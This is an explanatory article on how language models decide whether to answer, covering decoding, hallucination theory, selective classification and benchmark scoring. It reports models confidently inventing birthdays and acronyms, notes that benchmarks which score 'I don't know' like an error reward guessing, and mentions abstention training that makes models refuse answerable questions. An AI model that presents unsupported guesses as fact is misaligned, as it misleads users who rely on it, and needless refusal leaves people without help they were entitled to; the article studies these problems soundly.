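# Abstention, negative knowledge and admissibility filtering in generative models

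## What do abstention, negative knowledge and admissibility mean for a text generator?

A large language model is a program that computes which words are likely to come next in a text, and it writes by repeating this step. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on these models. They produce fluent text in response to almost any question, even when nothing in their training supports an answer.

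A text generator abstains when it declines to give a substantive answer because it lacks sufficient grounds for one. Negative knowledge is stored information that a statement is false, that an action fails, or that an answer is missing or unknown. An output is admissible if it meets a stated condition for release, such as having a valid form, citing a source or passing a check, and an admissibility filter releases only admissible outputs.

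### How a model arrives at a word

Language models work on tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. In the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) show a German title whose 12 words break into 27 tokens. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and some current models have more than 200,000, according to *Words as Difference Makers* (2026).

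At each step the network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. Scores can be any real number, negative ones included. A function called the softmax turns them into probabilities: it raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results sum to one. For a token i with score u_i,

p_i = exp(u_i) / Σ_j exp(u_j)

Jurafsky and Martin give an example of this with the phrase "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary of four words. The scores 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

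The software then picks a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Sampling, the more common method, draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "the" would turn up in about a third of runs. The software adds the chosen token to the text, the network computes new probabilities, and the loop continues until the software picks a special token that marks the end of the sequence. Before the softmax, the software divides the scores by a setting called temperature. Lower temperatures favour the most probable tokens, and higher ones even out the probabilities. At a temperature of 0.5 the probability of "all" rises to 0.59, at 0.1 it reaches 0.95, and at 100 all four words have a probability of 0.25.

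Even in that last case, where the probabilities favour no word, the step yields a token, because the exponential of any score is positive and the probabilities sum to one. The end marker is also a token. If the loop picks it first, the user gets an empty reply with no indication of why.

A model can nonetheless express ignorance in words. Multiplying the next-token probabilities along a string gives the probability of the whole string, as the *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) set out:

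P(x_1, …, x_n) = P(x_1) · P(x_2 | x_1) · … · P(x_n | x_1, …, x_{n−1})

"I don't know" is a string that a text generator can produce. It has some probability after every question, and training can raise or lower that probability, which matters when assessing papers' claims that softmax models cannot represent ignorance. But the phrase competes with every other plausible continuation. Jurafsky and Martin explain that answers are high-probability continuations of questions because models learn from a great deal of text in which answers follow questions, including lists of frequently asked questions.

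### The birthday question

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author. They told it to reply with the day and month only if it knew. In three attempts it returned "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01", all of which were wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

As an invented example, suppose a model assigns a probability of 10% to "I don't know" and spreads the other 90% evenly over 365 dates. Each date then has a probability of about 0.25%. "I don't know" is about forty times as probable as any single date, but sampling still produces a date nine times out of ten.

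Greedy decoding does not reliably produce the phrase, because it chooses token by token, so the result can depend on the date format even when the probabilities of the complete answers are the same. If answers open with the name of a month, no month gets more than 7.6%, so the word "I" is the most likely first token at 10% and the model declines. If they open with a two-digit day and each digit is a separate token, the digit 1 covers every day from the 10th to the 19th and gets about 30%, so the model names a date.

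The three dates are hallucinations, meaning fluent output that is false or unsupported but presented as fact. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work published in *Nature*, uses a narrower description, "confident, plausible falsehoods". Its opening example is the question of what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude offered an investment fund and DeepSeek offered "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and all three were wrong.

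The wider and narrower definitions treat lucky guesses differently. A blind guess at a birthday is right about once in 365 tries, but even the correct guess has no support. For anyone who wants to rely on the system, it is no better than the other 364, which is a reason to keep "unsupported" in the definition.

A model can hallucinate even when the prompt contains the information it needs. Asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, the same DeepSeek model answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. Researchers call an error like this intrinsic because it contradicts the prompt. The birthday answers are extrinsic errors, which contradict the training data or the outside world. They also fit the term confabulation, which *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses for answers that are given without sufficient knowledge and are arbitrary or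 mutually inconsistent when the question is repeated.

### Missing knowledge and open questions

Uncertainty is epistemic when the system lacks knowledge, and aleatoric when it lies in the question or the world, so that more training would not remove it. A person's birthday is a clear example of epistemic uncertainty. The date is fixed and somebody knows it, but a model cannot work it out from patterns in other people's birthdays, so it can know the date only if it has encountered it.

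Some questions have no single correct answer, even for a model with perfect recall of everything ever written. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of abstention in language models, collects examples from earlier datasets. "What causes the symptoms?" leaves out which symptoms. A question about who sings "Now that we found love" has more than one good answer. Nobody can know what the fastest form of transport will be in 2050.

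The distinction matters in practice because a model that lacks knowledge should search for it, and admit ignorance if the search fails, while a model facing an ambiguous question should ask the user to clarify. If two researchers share a name, for example, "Which one do you mean?" is more useful than "I don't know". Wen and colleagues describe a method that separates the two cases by adding clarifications to the input and treating any uncertainty that remains as epistemic.

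The line between epistemic and irreducible uncertainty is not always sharp. Kalai and colleagues count questions about unlisted birthdays among those that will stay unanswerable however much search improves and models grow. The uncertainty is still epistemic, since the person and their parents know the date.

A low token probability can mean that the system lacks a fact, that the question is vague, or that the language offers many ways to say the same thing, and token probabilities alone don't reveal which. In the textbook example, the top word after "So long and thanks for" had a probability of only 0.44 because several wordings fit, though no fact was missing.

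### Declining for want of grounds, and declining on principle

A chatbot that replies "I can't help with that" may lack the information or be withholding it. In a safety refusal, the system declines a request because it is harmful or forbidden, regardless of what the system knows. Researchers often use "abstention" for both safety refusals and failures to answer for lack of information. Wen and colleagues define it as "the refusal to answer a query" and include refusals on grounds of harm.

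*Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques* (Vasisht, Kaur and Pruthi, 2024) uses "abstention" for refusals that have even less to do with ignorance. The study tested techniques meant to make models refuse every question about a harmless topic, such as rivers, and measured how far the refusals extended. Most techniques produced refusals on more than 80% of questions about the banned topic, but the rate fell by 19% on average for narrower topics within it, such as the Nile. Because the models still knew about rivers, the experiment shows how well a ban works but doesn't test whether a model can recognize what it does not know.

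Abstention and safety refusal should be kept separate because they should change differently as a model learns more. The model should abstain less, since it has grounds for more answers, but its safety refusals should not decrease in the same way and might well increase. A single "refusal rate" combines the two, and automatic counting makes this easy to miss. Vasisht and colleagues detected refusals by looking for phrases such as "I cannot" and "I'm unable to", with an additional check on length, and their detector agreed with human labels 93.8% of the time. That is accurate enough for their purpose, but such phrases don't show why the model refused.

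The survey by Wen and colleagues defines abstention broadly, but its framework usefully separates three places where a system can decide whether to abstain: the query, the model and human values.

- From the query, a function a(x) rates how answerable the question x is. An ambiguous or incomplete question scores low for any model.
- From the model, c(x, y) rates confidence in a particular draft answer y. Questions about little-known people belong here; the survey's example is the occupation of Christoph Schlingensief.
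- From human values, h(x) rates the request and h(x, y) the draft, for safety, privacy, fairness and the like.

Each function returns a value from 0 to 1. If any value is 0, the system abstains fully. If all are 1, it returns the answer. Otherwise, another function, M, combines the values into a degree of abstention, such as a hedged or partial reply. The answerability check and the first values check require only the question, so they can run before the model writes anything, but the system can measure confidence in a draft only after the model has written it.

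Wen and colleagues let the designer choose M, which could be a weighted average or a set of thresholds, so their framework doesn't settle how the decision is made. It does show that a question about someone's birthday can fail in three separate ways: the name may be ambiguous, the model may not know the date, or the date may be private. Declining to answer is abstention in the strict sense only in the first two cases.

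### Three mechanisms, one birthday

When asked for the birthday, an abstaining system returns "I don't know" instead of "03-07". The model may have learned to produce the phrase itself, or a gate outside the model may compare a confidence score with a threshold and withhold the date. Either way, the system needs some signal that its answer is doubtful. If the signal is poor, the system can give wrong answers and withhold right ones. Wen and colleagues report several studies in which training a model to abstain made it turn down questions it could have answered.

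Negative knowledge is definite information that a possible answer is wrong or that no answer is on record. For a question about a date, a system might hold the information that 3 July is wrong, or that no public source records the date. Ruling out 3 July barely helps because 364 candidates remain, though ruling out one answer would settle a question with only two. Knowing that no public source records the date is much more useful, because it rules out giving any date and gives the system a positive reason to decline. A bare "I don't know" gives no such reason, so the user cannot tell whether further searching is worthwhile.

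An admissibility filter works on the output. The model can generate any date, but the system releases it only if, say, a source comes with it. A false date can still pass, because the filter checks only that there is a source, and the source can be wrong. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, tested a filter that scored answers partly on how much of their wording appeared in the supplied text. On ten questions for which two supplied texts contradicted each other, it let GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini answer seven times out of ten when they should have abstained. The model had picked one side, and the filter found the answer's wording in the text that supported it.

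In a working system, the mechanisms depend on one another. A filter that rejects every candidate date returns an abstention, and a stored note that no date exists can trigger that abstention.

The three ideas differ greatly in maturity. Abstention is the most developed because it draws on selective prediction, the study of models that can decline to answer. Researchers judge these models by how much they answer and how often those answers are wrong. The field has had a formal theory since at least 2010 and was well established before chatbots. But Wen and colleagues found no research on abstention during pretraining, the first and largest stage of learning from text.

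Work on negative knowledge comes from databases, logic and training on labelled errors rather than from a single field. "Admissibility control" is mostly a label in recent proposals, many of which have not been peer reviewed. Hintsanen's filter is the same kind of method, though it doesn't use the name, and the evidence for it is fairly typical. Its main test used 50 questions on three older OpenAI models. A workshop accepted an earlier version of the manuscript, but the current one still has a placeholder for its journal identifier. Constrained decoding, one part of admissibility filtering, is routine engineering by comparison. Before the model chooses each token, software removes the tokens that would break a rule, which can guarantee that a birthday is written as two digits, a hyphen and two digits, such as "03-07".

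## When is it better to decline than to answer?

Whether to answer a doubtful question depends on how likely the answer is to be right and how much worse a wrong answer would be than no answer. Engineers faced this problem long before chatbots, when they built machines to read printed characters. Worn print and device noise can make a character ambiguous, and the machine can either output its best guess or reject the character. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) assigned a loss to each outcome and looked for the system with the lowest expected loss. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) described the best rule for rejecting characters and how the error rate relates to the rejection rate.

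### Deriving the threshold

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how bad errors are. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected score for giving it is

E = p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

Abstaining scores 0, so answering is better whenever E is above 0. Multiplying by 1 − t turns that condition into p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. The pt terms cancel, leaving p > t, so the system should answer only if the probability of being right exceeds t.

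Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in benchmark instructions and penalizing wrong answers accordingly. If a correct answer earns 1 point and declining earns 0, the penalty at t = 0.75 is 3 points. An answer with a 60% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it is better to decline. At 80%, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so it is better to answer. The penalty rises to 9 points at a threshold of 0.9 and 99 points at 0.99. With no penalty, t is 0 and any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining.

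This is Chow's rule in the form of a scoring scheme. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, state the rule as abstaining whenever the most probable option has a probability below t, where t depends on the relative penalties for errors and abstentions. In the example with t = 0.75, a wrong answer scores 4 points less than a right one, and an abstention scores 1 point less. Abstaining therefore loses a quarter as many points as an error, so the system should abstain when the chance of error is above a quarter.

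The rule also applies when some errors are worse than others. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, state it in terms of expected loss, so that a system should answer if the expected loss from answering is below the loss from declining. Suppose the loss is 0.5 for declining, 1 for a harmless error and 50 for a dangerous one. An answer about a drug dose that is 98% likely to be right, but dangerous if wrong, has an expected loss of 0.02 × 50 = 1, so the system should decline. It should answer a trivia question even if it is only 60% likely to be right, because the error would be harmless and the expected loss is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4.

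All of this assumes that the probability of being right is known. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) point out in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* that Chow's analysis assumed fully known distributions. A text generator's token probabilities don't directly give the probability that its answer is right.

### Coverage and risk

The costs can be as hard to obtain as the probabilities. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of an autopilot that can disengage and alert the driver: it is hard to say how many needless alerts are as bad as one driving error. Researchers therefore often leave costs out and measure two rates instead. Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers, and risk is the share of the given answers that are wrong:

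coverage = answers given / questions asked

risk = wrong answers given / answers given

El-Yaniv and Wiener gave general definitions of both and adopted the term "selective classification". A classifier picks a label from a fixed list. Their selective classifier is a pair of functions (f, g), where f picks the label and g determines whether to release it.

A model's accuracy on the questions it answers and its coverage, the share of questions it answers, each mean little without the other. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right with one that answers 80% and gets 90% right. Out of all questions, the first model answers 4.95% correctly and 0.05% incorrectly, while the second answers 72% correctly and 8% incorrectly. These totals don't show which model is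 better at choosing what to answer, since the second might also reach 99% accuracy if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about. The paper therefore compares methods at the same coverage.

A system with an adjustable threshold has a coverage value and a risk value at each setting. The table illustrates this with ten hypothetical answers, sorted by confidence. Each row shows the coverage and risk if the system releases that answer and all those above it.

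| Confidence | Outcome | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | right | 10% | 0% |
| 0.95 | right | 20% | 0% |
| 0.91 | right | 30% | 0% |
| 0.86 | wrong | 40% | 25% |
| 0.82 | right | 50% | 20% |
| 0.74 | right | 60% | 16.7% |
| 0.66 | wrong | 70% | 28.6% |
| 0.58 | right | 80% | 25% |
| 0.45 | wrong | 90% | 33.3% |
| 0.30 | wrong | 100% | 40% |

Plotting the last column against the one before it gives the risk-coverage curve. It generally rises from left to right, but it is jagged because there are so few answers. A threshold of 0.75 releases five answers, one of them wrong, for a score of 4 − 3 = 1 under the scheme above. Releasing all ten would score 6 − 12 = −6.

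A designer can use the curve to solve either of two problems, which *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) treats separately. The first is to maximise coverage without exceeding a set risk. If the limit is 20%, the system can release six of the ten answers. The second is to minimise risk while keeping coverage at or above a set level. If the system must answer at least 80% of these questions, its risk is 25%.

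Franc and colleagues proved that the optimal policy for both problems has the same form as Chow's rule and differs only in the cut-off. The system picks the answer with the lowest expected loss and releases it if that loss is below the cut-off, with a random draw in some borderline cases. If the designer limits the average risk, the cut-off for a single answer can be higher than that limit. The sixth answer in the table has a stated 26% chance of being wrong, above the 20% limit, but the safer answers bring the average down. A user who receives the sixth answer therefore faces a higher risk than the advertised average.

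The area under the risk-coverage curve summarizes the curve in one number, and lower is better. For the ten answers, averaging the risk column gives about 0.19. Franc and colleagues interpret the area as the expected risk when every coverage level is equally likely. Random ordering would give 0.40 on average, the same as the overall error rate. Even perfect ordering, with all six right answers ahead of the four wrong ones, would give 0.11, because at high coverage the system has to release some wrong answers. The area therefore reflects both how often the model is right and how well its confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, so a model can lower it just by answering more questions correctly.

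### Calibration and ranking

Confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the model is right, so that 70% of the answers given at 70% confidence are right. Suppose a model gives every answer 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but a threshold of 0.6 releases every answer and a threshold of 0.75 releases none. Releasing a random half of the answers leaves the error rate at 30%. The confidence accurately predicts the overall error rate but doesn't help identify which answers are wrong.

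Finding them requires good ranking, meaning that right answers tend to get higher scores than wrong ones. If the ten confidences in the table were squeezed between 0.90 and 0.99 without changing their order, the model would be badly calibrated, because it would have at least 90% confidence in every answer but get only six of the ten right. The coverage and risk columns would not change, because the curve depends only on the order.

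Geifman and El-Yaniv used a network's highest softmax probability as its confidence. Selecting which answers to give requires only a coherent ranking, so this can work even if, as critics had objected, such values should not be treated as real probabilities. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the method had an error rate of 10% at 60% coverage. A more elaborate method, which repeats the computation with parts of the network randomly switched off and measures how much the result varies, had an error rate above 20% at the same coverage.

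Chow's rule compares a probability with a fixed threshold, so it needs accurate probabilities as well as a good ranking. With the squeezed confidences and t = 0.75, the system would release all ten answers and score −6. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a study of image classification from remote-sensing data, showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. When the ranking is good and only the scale is wrong, a simpler fix is to test the system on questions with known answers and set the threshold where the measured risk is acceptable.

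### How far a threshold can guarantee the risk

A threshold may look safe on a test sample only by luck, so Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm, Selection with Guaranteed Risk, computes an upper bound on the true error rate. It sorts labelled examples by confidence, tries a threshold in the middle and calculates the bound from the number of errors among the released answers. If the bound is below the target, the algorithm tries a lower threshold to release more answers. Otherwise it tries a higher one. With 5,000 examples the search takes 13 steps. Each step is another chance for a threshold to look safe by luck, so the algorithm divides the permitted probability of failure among the steps.

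The researchers set that probability at 0.1% and the target error rate at 2%. On ImageNet, a network called ResNet-50 answered 59% of held-out images and got 1.9% of those wrong, where an answer counted as right if the correct label was among the network's top five guesses. When only the top guess counted, the network answered 26% of images at the same target.

Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, apply the same idea to language models. For each threshold on a list, their method computes an upper bound on the error rate among released answers. It then chooses the threshold that releases the most answers among those whose bound meets the target. If none does, it reports that the target is unattainable. The bound can be well above the observed error rate. If 5% of 500 released answers are wrong, the simpler of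 their two bounds is 5% + √(ln 20 / 1,000), or about 10.5%, for a single threshold at 95% confidence. That is too high to certify a risk of 10%.

The proof requires fixing a list of thresholds in advance and dividing the probability of failure among them. The pseudocode in the paper takes its thresholds from the test data and doesn't divide the probability, so anyone implementing the method should follow the theorem. The guarantee also assumes that future questions come from the same distribution as the test questions, so it no longer applies if users start asking about more obscure people.

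Guaranteeing zero errors is harder still. El-Yaniv and Wiener studied an idealised setting without noise, in which one of the rules available to the learner is perfectly correct. The learner keeps every rule that fits the training examples and answers only where all of them agree. It then never errs, and no other strategy with that guarantee can answer more questions. If the number of possible rules is finite, the share of questions it must decline shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of training examples. With infinitely many rules, that share may not shrink. Even for linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a straight boundary, they constructed a case in which the learner must decline every question to avoid errors. They also showed that it can answer a substantial share of questions when the data are milder, such as mixtures of bell-shaped distributions.

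### When the average improves and a group loses

A risk figure is an average over everyone who uses the system. If 90% of the questions come from a group with a risk of 2% and 10% from a group with a risk of 40%, the overall risk is 5.8%, which meets a guarantee of at most 6%.

Abstention can widen differences in accuracy between groups. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested image and text classifiers on five datasets in which a misleading cue often accompanies the correct label. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task is to tell whether someone is blond, and most blond people in the data are women. Blond men made up 1,387 of 162,770 training examples and tended to be the group with the lowest accuracy. The researchers gradually raised the confidence threshold and measured accuracy for each group.

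Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the models answered less often. On MultiNLI, where the task is to judge how two sentences relate logically, cutting coverage (the share of examples answered) from 100% to 50% raised accuracy in the worst group from 65% to 75%. Accuracy in the second-worst group rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap between the two grew from 12 to 20 percentage points. On CelebA, accuracy in the worst group fell as the model answered less often. Results for the worst group were mixed on the other three datasets. One of these contains chest X-rays, in which models can learn to detect the tube that treats fluid around the lung instead of the fluid itself. They then miss patients without a tube, who may be untreated.

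To check whether abstention itself favoured some groups, Jones and colleagues built a comparison with the same numbers of right and wrong answers at each threshold, drawn at random regardless of group. The worst group did better in that comparison than with the real confidence scores. The models made many of their errors on this group with high confidence, so a threshold didn't remove them.

Raising the confidence threshold for answering can lower accuracy. If each right answer has a value equal to its confidence, and each wrong answer has the same value with a minus sign, raising the threshold removes the values nearest zero. In an invented example, the values follow a bell curve centred at 0.25 with a standard deviation of 1. About 60% of the answers are right, and a threshold of 1 raises that to 68%. If the curve is centred at −0.25 instead, the same threshold lowers accuracy from 40%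 to 32%, because most of the confident answers are wrong. Jones and colleagues proved that, for a broad family of symmetric distributions that includes the bell curve, accuracy rises steadily with the threshold if it starts above 50% and falls steadily if it starts below.

The remedy they tested was group distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model to minimise its loss on whichever group it handles worst. Accuracy before any abstention became much more even across groups, and raising the threshold then improved accuracy for the worst group on all five datasets, at a rate close to that of the random comparison. Small gaps remained on the X-rays and on a set of bird photographs. The method needs a group label for every training example, which is often unavailable. The experiments also cover only classifiers with two or three possible labels, so they don't measure the size of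 the effect in chatbots that answer open questions.

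## Why do language models guess when they do not know?

DeepSeek-V3 guessed every time it was asked for a stranger's birthday, although even a tiny penalty for errors would make declining the better choice. Kalai and colleagues trace such guesses to two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate text, and they prove that a model that does this well will produce some falsehoods even if its training text contains none. Later training should remove these falsehoods, but most benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, give "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer.

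Kalai and Vempala (2023) had already proved a narrower result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. It concerns facts that can't be worked out from a rule, such as what someone had for lunch last Tuesday. A calibrated model makes false claims of this kind at a rate close to the share of such facts in its training data that appear there exactly once. If half of the lunch posts in the data appear once, about half of the lunch posts the model writes will be false. Their analysis included neither prompts nor the option to answer "I don't know", and the 2025 paper added both.

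### Using a generator to check statements

The newer proof compares writing valid statements with recognizing them. It assumes a finite set of plausible statements, each either valid or an error, and training text that contains only valid ones. "I don't know" counts as valid. The recognition task is to sort valid statements from errors in an imaginary test, where half the items come from the training text and half are errors picked at random.

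Any language model can take this test. Let |E| be the number of possible errors and |V| the number of valid statements. The model's verdict on a statement is "valid" if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, and "error" otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, and err_iiv is the model's error rate on the "is it valid?" test. The miscalibration δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and the share of the training text that those statements make up.

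The factor of 2 comes from looking separately at the two mistakes a classifier can make:

- It can accept a falsehood. Each falsehood makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model must have given it a probability above 1/|E| to accept it. The model therefore generates that falsehood at least twice as often as it appears in the test.
- It can reject a valid statement. Valid statements fill half the test, so twice the rate of these mistakes equals the share of the training text that falls below the threshold. A calibrated model puts about the same share of its own output below the threshold. At most |V|/|E| of that output can be valid, since there are only |V| valid statements and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest is false.

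The invented birthday example from earlier illustrates the bound. Suppose the training distribution gives the correct date 90% of the time and "I don't know" 10% of the time, but the model has never seen the date. The model says "I don't know" 10% of the time and spreads the other 90% evenly over 365 dates, or about 0.247% each. The threshold is 1/364, about 0.275%, so the classifier rejects every date, including the right one. The right date makes up 45% of the test, so err_iiv is 0.45. There are two valid answers and 364 errors, and δ is 0 because the model and the training distribution give "I don't know" equally often. The bound is 2 × 0.45 − 2/364, or 89.5%. The model's actual error rate is 0.9 × 364/365, or 89.8%.

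The argument depends on δ being small. Pretraining minimises a loss that is high when the model gives low probability to the training text. If the model puts too much probability above the threshold, scaling all those probabilities down by a common factor lowers the loss. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the slope of the loss with respect to that factor, so training should push δ towards zero in any model that can make this adjustment. OpenAI's measurements fit this. On a multiple-choice exam, GPT-4's probabilities closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but less closely after reinforcement learning, a later stage that trains a model on scores for its answers.

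### Facts that appear once

Calculating the bound requires an estimate of how many questions concern facts missing from the training data. A method that goes back to Alan Turing provides one. If we remove one training example at random, the chance that its subject appears nowhere else in the data is the share of examples whose subject appears exactly once. This share, called the singleton rate, therefore estimates the chance that the next question will be about someone who is not in the training data.

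For someone new, the model's output cannot depend on the right date. The proof in Kalai and colleagues' supplement uses this by drawing the missing dates at random after training has finished. Whatever verdicts the classifier has already settled on, it is then wrong half the time on average, and doubling that gives the full share of answers about unseen people. For birthdays, with N training examples and a singleton rate sr, the result holds with a probability of at least 99%:

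err ≥ sr − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

If 20 million of 100 million training examples concern people who appear only once, the singleton rate is 20%. The lower bound on the error rate subtracts two terms from this, 0.5% and 1.5%, so a perfectly calibrated model must get at least 18% of its answers wrong. With only a million examples and the same singleton rate, the second subtracted term grows to almost 12% and the lower bound drops below 8%. The bound can't be much higher than the singleton rate, because the supplement also constructs a calibrated model that errs at most 20.1% of the time with 100 million examples.

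The constructed model memorises the birthdays of people who appear once, and all its errors concern people it has never seen. People who appear once are therefore not necessarily the ones a model gets wrong, but their number matters because it indicates how many people are unseen. The 18% is a share of answers, weighted by how often each person comes up, rather than a share of people.

The theorem assumes error-free training text, one correct answer per question, only one way to write that answer, and users who ask the same mix of questions as the training data. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors where these assumptions fail. They also assume that every answer is random and independent of the others. If answers are related, the model could make fewer errors, because one answer can reveal another. For example, twins share a birthday, so one twin's date of birth can reveal the other's.

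*Innovation* (2026), a follow-up to the work of Kalai and Vempala, points out that their framework counts a statement as a fact if it belongs to the distribution of documents that the training data come from. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that Wikipedia doesn't contain, even a true one. The theorems are therefore about fidelity to the source, and apply to truth only as far as the source is accurate and complete.

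The singleton argument also doesn't explain some well-known hallucinations. Chatbots became notorious for inventing books and articles, even though real ones usually appear many times, on publishers' pages, in CVs and in other people's references, so their singleton rate should be low. Kalai and Vempala concluded that the statistics of pretraining don't force these errors, and suggested limited model capacity as one possible cause.

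The 2025 paper covers such cases under "poor models", where the pattern is learnable but the model can't represent it or has not fitted it well. Its simplest example is an old type of model that predicts each word from the previous two. It can't determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow "completely out of", because "she" or "he" came too early in the sentence, so it is wrong at least half the time. Better models can avoid this kind of error. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in DEEPSEEK, but DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled out the word and correctly counted one D.

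### A model that declines can avoid the floor

None of this makes hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never hallucinates because it answers only with a calculator or from a fixed list of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. Kalai and Vempala had also cautioned that their own result does not make hallucination inevitable, despite their paper's title, "Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate".

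The formula allows for this through δ. If a model always replies "I don't know" to the birthday question, it gives that phrase a probability of 100%, while the training distribution gives it 10%, so δ is 0.9. The bound then falls to just below zero, so it no longer requires any errors. A model that avoids the errors has to stop matching its training text. Its confidence in the answers it does give can still be accurate, which is what calibration means in selective prediction.

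Adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't stop a model from guessing. A calibrated model uses the phrase as often as the text does, and that frequency depends on what the writers knew. An obituary writer knows the date of birth and states it, so a model that imitates obituaries will state a date too, whether or not it has seen the right one. A step after pretraining has to connect the phrase to gaps in the model's own knowledge.

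### Benchmarks that reward guessing

Developers use later training to reduce hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues agree that it helps, but they attribute the remaining guesses partly to how benchmarks score answers. When a wrong answer scores no worse than declining to answer, guessing raises the expected score, as it does for students in exams that don't deduct marks for errors. Web search doesn't remove this incentive, because a model that finds nothing can still raise its expected score by guessing.

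Kalai and colleagues checked how common such scoring was in ten benchmarks from four influential leaderboards as they stood in June 2025. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They included GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which are multiple-choice exams, and SWE-bench, where admitting uncertainty scores the same as submitting a faulty patch. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an unhelpful reply gets 3 or 4 and a fair one with factual errors can get 5 or 6, so "I don't know" could score lower than a hallucination. Several of the ten also use language models as graders, which sometimes accept wrong answers if they are long.

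The table compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, and shows how much an accuracy score can leave out. Kalai and colleagues published one set of results in an OpenAI post in September 2025 and ran the test again for the *Nature* version. For the last two rows, the prompt stated that only correct answers would earn credit and instructed the models to guess if unsure.

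| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI post | GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| OpenAI post | o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| *Nature* | GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| *Nature* | o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| *Nature*, told to guess | GPT-5-mini | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| *Nature*, told to guess | o4-mini | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

The older o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini on both ordinary tests, but it gives roughly three or more times as many wrong answers. When both models guess, GPT-5-mini scores slightly higher, so its lower accuracy on the ordinary tests came from declining to answer, not from knowing less.

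The figures also suggest that GPT-5-mini mostly declined questions it would have got wrong. When told to guess, it answered 61.7 percentage points more of the questions but got only 5.8 points more right. If its other answers stayed about the same, roughly 9% of the extra guesses were right, compared with 43% of the answers it gave without being told to guess. It was still far from cautious, since more than half of its answers in the ordinary *Nature* test were wrong. With a penalty of 1 point per error, it would have scored below a program that always declines.

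### Would different scoring fix it?

Kalai and colleagues propose adding the stated penalties described earlier to established benchmarks, because separate hallucination tests already exist and have had little influence. Some national exams have used penalties for years, but Kalai and colleagues want them stated because they argue that a ranking can't be fair otherwise. A model that isn't told the penalty has to settle on some level of caution, and no level is best for every penalty. Stating the penalty lets the model apply the threshold rule, which is best whatever the penalty is.

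The *Nature* version, published in April 2026, calls such questions "open rubric" and adds an experiment with four models. The experiment tests a simple precaution in which the model answers twice and then judges whether the two answers agree. If they don't, the system declines to answer. Each cell in the table shows the average SimpleQA score without the precaution and then with it.

| Model | No penalty, rule not stated | No penalty, rule stated | Penalty of 1, rule not stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
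|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

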